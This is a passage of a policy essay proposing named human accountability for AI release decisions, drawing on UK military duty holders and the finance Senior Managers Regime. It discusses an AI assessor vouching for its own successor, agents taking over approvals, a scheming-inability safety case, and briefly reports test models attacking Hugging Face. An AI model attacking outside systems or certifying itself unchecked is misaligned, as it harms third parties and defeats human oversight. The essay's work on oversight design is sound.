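After the review, the ministry set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, and a system of duty holders. A duty holder is personally and legally accountable for the risk to life from particular aircraft. Under the regulator's *RA 1020*, the head of each service is a duty holder and appoints others by name. Those appointed must have relevant experience and formally accept the job, and the regulator must endorse them.

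Duty holders must stop routine flying if they can't show that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The ordinary chain of command may not direct or try to influence them on this. If a duty holder's safety objection to a budget decision is overruled, a named official of at least two-star rank must own the decision to overrule it, and the duty holder still doesn't have to accept the risk. A commander can order a flight outside the duty holder's limits when the operation requires it, but then owns the extra risk.

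The September 2025 edition of the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1210* assigns more serious risks to more senior duty holders. An accident counts as catastrophic if it could kill one member of the public or three of the ministry's own people. New duty holders must review every existing risk to life and decide whether they are content with it.

The rules also require more care than the Hand formula does. A risk is as low as reasonably practicable only when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the Model N executive had thought the chance of an accident was 0.5%. The $20 million review would have averted $15 million of expected harm, so the executive could have skipped it under the Hand formula. A duty holder probably couldn't skip it, because $20 million isn't grossly disproportionate to $15 million.

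Fatal military crashes are rare, so it is hard to say how many lives the system has saved. The NAD Group's *Remembering Nimrod XV230* credits the review with far-reaching improvements, but that is the ministry's own account, published by the part of it that buys and supports equipment.

### Senior managers in British finance

Britain introduced a similar system for banks in 2016, after the financial crisis, and later extended it to most financial firms. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a regulator must approve each senior manager before they start. Each has a statement of responsibilities that sets out what they personally answer for, and the firm keeps a map showing how these fit together. After a failure, the regulator can look up who was responsible for the area that failed.

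The regulator can penalize a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and the manager didn't take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps but dropped the idea before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove they didn't.

The closest case to Model N involves TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The platform failed and locked many customers out of their accounts. The bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had accepted a supplier's assurance of readiness without questioning it enough. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines.

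Few senior managers have paid public fines like this. In the best-known early case, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Still, when the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of those surveyed said it had improved individual behavior. They were answering their own regulator, so the figure is probably too high. But the statements may make managers more careful even if fines are rare, because a manager who has signed one can't easily assume that a problem is someone else's responsibility.

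A financial manager is liable under this test only if the firm has broken a rule. If lawmakers copied the regime for AI, the Model N executive could not be held liable unless a rule required the review. Lawmakers could fix this by making it a breach to rely on an AI assessor without knowing how often it misses serious flaws.

### Choosing someone who can refuse

A developer could combine the best parts of both systems. Before it relies on an AI assessor, it should name one person who is responsible for the decision and can refuse, delay or limit what the company wants to do.

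The main choice is between the chief executive and a safety officer. The chief executive has the authority but also the strongest reason to release on time. A safety officer can be more detached but is easier to overrule. The duty-holder rules suggest a sensible compromise, in which the safety officer decides and the chief executive can overrule them only by signing a separate statement accepting the risk. The officer's pay shouldn't depend on launch dates.

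Companies need an owner for internal decisions as well as public releases. Pistillo and colleagues include costly training runs, larger experiments, use of a model by the company's own staff and any weakening of oversight of AI agents. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in testing at OpenAI.

If the owner of a decision never says no, the role has probably become a formality. If one proposal in ten deserves a refusal or a delay, an owner who judges correctly has only about a 12% chance of approving 20 in a row.

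### Deciding what that person must understand

Nobody can personally check everything in the safety case for an advanced model. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that AI can now produce a coherent safety case that no human really understands. They propose that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, arguing that he or she understands enough to make this particular decision.

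For each part of the evidence, the decision-maker says whether they can explain and defend it themselves or are deferring to someone else. If they defer, they have to say why that person deserves their trust. They also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. An executive doesn't need to know how a test works if only the result matters. If the decision depends on how the test works, the executive has to learn it, find someone they have good reason to trust, or not decide.

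The company has to decide how much an executive must understand before relying on an AI assessor. At a minimum, the executive should be able to explain who will use the new model, what it can do, which assumptions the safety argument depends on, how often the assessor misses serious flaws, how staff measured this, and what would happen to outsiders if the assessor were wrong. They should explain this to a skeptical colleague, without slides or help from an AI. Barrett and colleagues also suggest testing whether the decision-maker can find the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument.

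A team tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. The team couldn't justify using the agent as first proposed, so it added controls and changed the question to whether the company should invest in more controls and evidence. Writing the statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding, although they had worked on the analysis themselves. They designed the tests of understanding but didn't take them, so there is no evidence yet that executives who pass would make better decisions.

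Barrett and colleagues point out that a chief executive may defer to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to safety engineers. A chain like this failed in the Nimrod case because the people at the handovers trusted work they hadn't read. When the assessor is an AI, the last engineer may be deferring to it, and the only way to tell whether that is justified is to measure how often the AI misses problems.

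If the statement hardly changes from one model to the next, or the list of things not understood is empty, someone is probably just filling in a form.

### Recording claims, checks and dissents

For each important claim by the AI assessor, the record should show who checked it, how, and what they found. The company has to choose what counts as a check. Rerunning a test or planting flaws should count, but reading the AI's summary or asking another model from the same family shouldn't.

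The number of unchecked claims should appear at the top of the first page. BAE could hardly have passed off the Nimrod safety case as complete if everyone at the meeting had seen on that page that 40% of the hazards were still open.

The record should also be short. Haddon-Cave complained of safety cases that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and of consultants who produced huge documents partly to justify their invoices. AI makes long documents very easy to produce, so this problem is likely to get worse. Haddon-Cave recommended calling the documents "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers instead of arguing that a system was safe.

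Anyone who worked on the assessment should be able to add a dissent in their own words, and whoever owns the decision should have to answer it. A long series of releases without any dissent is a bad sign, because people are probably afraid to object rather than all in agreement. It is also a bad sign if checks are dated after the company announced the launch.

### Fixing when approval ends

Approval should have an expiry date and conditions that end it sooner. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains why this matters especially for AI. Google DeepMind argued that its model was safe because it lacked certain abilities, but the company would be working to improve some of those abilities because they are commercially useful. The reviewers wanted the safety case to explain what behavior would invalidate it.

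Approval of Model N's successor might end after six months, or earlier if Model N turned out to have missed a serious flaw in any model, if the successor gained powerful new tools, or if monitoring of the successor stopped working. The developer must also be able to act on these conditions, which it can't do once people have downloaded the successor.

If the company relaxes the conditions whenever a model reaches them, they have become a formality. A company can have good reasons to change a limit, as Anthropic may have had when its benchmarks became too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. But the owner should have to explain in writing why the old limit was wrong.

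### Securing money for victims

The owner should also know how large an accident the company has chosen to prepare for, and whether it would pay with insurance, its own assets or a shared fund. If the company can't raise enough, it could limit the release so that it can afford the worst plausible accident. No fund could cover the very worst catastrophes, and the owner should treat that as a reason to refuse rather than leave the entry blank.

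If the company sets aside the same sum for every model even as its models become more capable, nobody is really estimating the possible harm. It is also a bad sign if nobody has checked whether the insurance covers a model that only an AI assessed.

### The completed record for Model N

Suppose that Model N's developer had never measured its miss rate, had $1 billion of insurance and had received no objections from staff. An honest record would have looked like this:

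| Entry | What the executive would have written |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release Model N's successor to the public without restrictions |
| Owner | The executive, who can refuse, delay or limit the release |
| AI assessor's claim | 0.1% chance of a serious accident in the first year |
| Assessor's independence | None; it is the new model's predecessor |
| Assessor's miss rate | Not measured |
| Independent checks | None |
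| Checks available but not used | Human review for $20 million |
| Reason for not using them | Too expensive for a 0.1% risk |
| Dissents | None |
| What the owner doesn't understand | How Model N reached 0.1%; the decision depends on this |
| Conditions that end approval | None |
| Money for victims | $1 billion of insurance; nothing set aside beyond that |

The entry for independent checks would have shown that the review was missing. The review was rejected as too expensive, but that is true only if the chance of an accident is below 0.67%, and the executive's only evidence for that was the estimate the review would have tested. This circular reasoning is easy to miss in a meeting but harder to miss when both entries are on one page.

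The executive might still have signed. Suppose that filling in the record would persuade half of executives in this position to buy the review. The average chance of an accident would fall from 2% to 1.4%. Per release, this would prevent $30 million of expected harm and cost an average of $10 million in reviews.

### What developers do now

Anthropic's process for Opus 4.6 came fairly close to this, since two identifiable people made the decision after receiving an internal critique of the evidence. The main weakness is that each could leave it to the other to object.

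OpenAI announced a more formal process in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. It has introduced safety cases, and it requires one review before its staff can use a research model and another before release. It can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These changes are improvements because the earlier review comes before staff start to depend on a model, and the halt makes it practical to withdraw approval.

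But the Nimrod also had a safety case, which went through three phases with an independent adviser. A review does little good if the people at the meeting haven't read the evidence or don't think it is their job to refuse. OpenAI could reassure outsiders by publishing who can say no at each stage and how often they have done so.

No one can answer for a decision unless it is clear what was decided, and Google DeepMind's published argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro did not make that clear to outside reviewers. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the argument to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

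All of these processes will come under pressure as AI agents produce more work. Pistillo and colleagues warn that human reviewers may have to choose between rubber-stamping that work and passing the approval to still more agents. Requiring a named person to approve certain decisions would prevent agents from approving them but could easily lead to rubber-stamping, which is why the tests of understanding matter.

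### Whether the named person is only a scapegoat

If the named person can't understand the evidence, they may only serve to take the blame, as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Naming people can also draw attention away from older causes. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a website critical of Haddon-Cave, argues that he wrongly dated the failures in military airworthiness to 1998 and disregarded evidence that they began earlier. If that is right, some of the people he named inherited a system that others had already run down.

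This objection would be very strong if the named person had to sign, but the procedure above lets them refuse. They must refuse if the decision depends on something that neither they nor anyone they have good reason to trust understands. If they sign anyway, they are to blame for claiming to understand something they didn't, because that claim was entirely within their control. The named person isn't necessarily to blame for the flaw itself. If staff hid evidence from them, as BAE hid the open hazards, most of the blame belongs to the staff. If they understood the evidence and every available check found no problems, they owe the victims an explanation but may have done nothing wrong.

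The person also needs time, staff and protection from retaliation. If a company appoints a junior employee, gives them two days to read an AI-written safety case and fires them after an accident, that employee is a scapegoat, whatever their job title. The blame should go to whoever set up the job that way. This is one reason to have a regulator endorse the appointment, as the Military Aviation Authority does for duty holders.

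AI systems may eventually become so complicated that no honest person could sign for an unrestricted release. A developer could then take smaller steps that someone does understand, as the team working on the fictional robotics company did. If the directors released the model anyway, they would have to answer for releasing a model that nobody at the company would vouch for.
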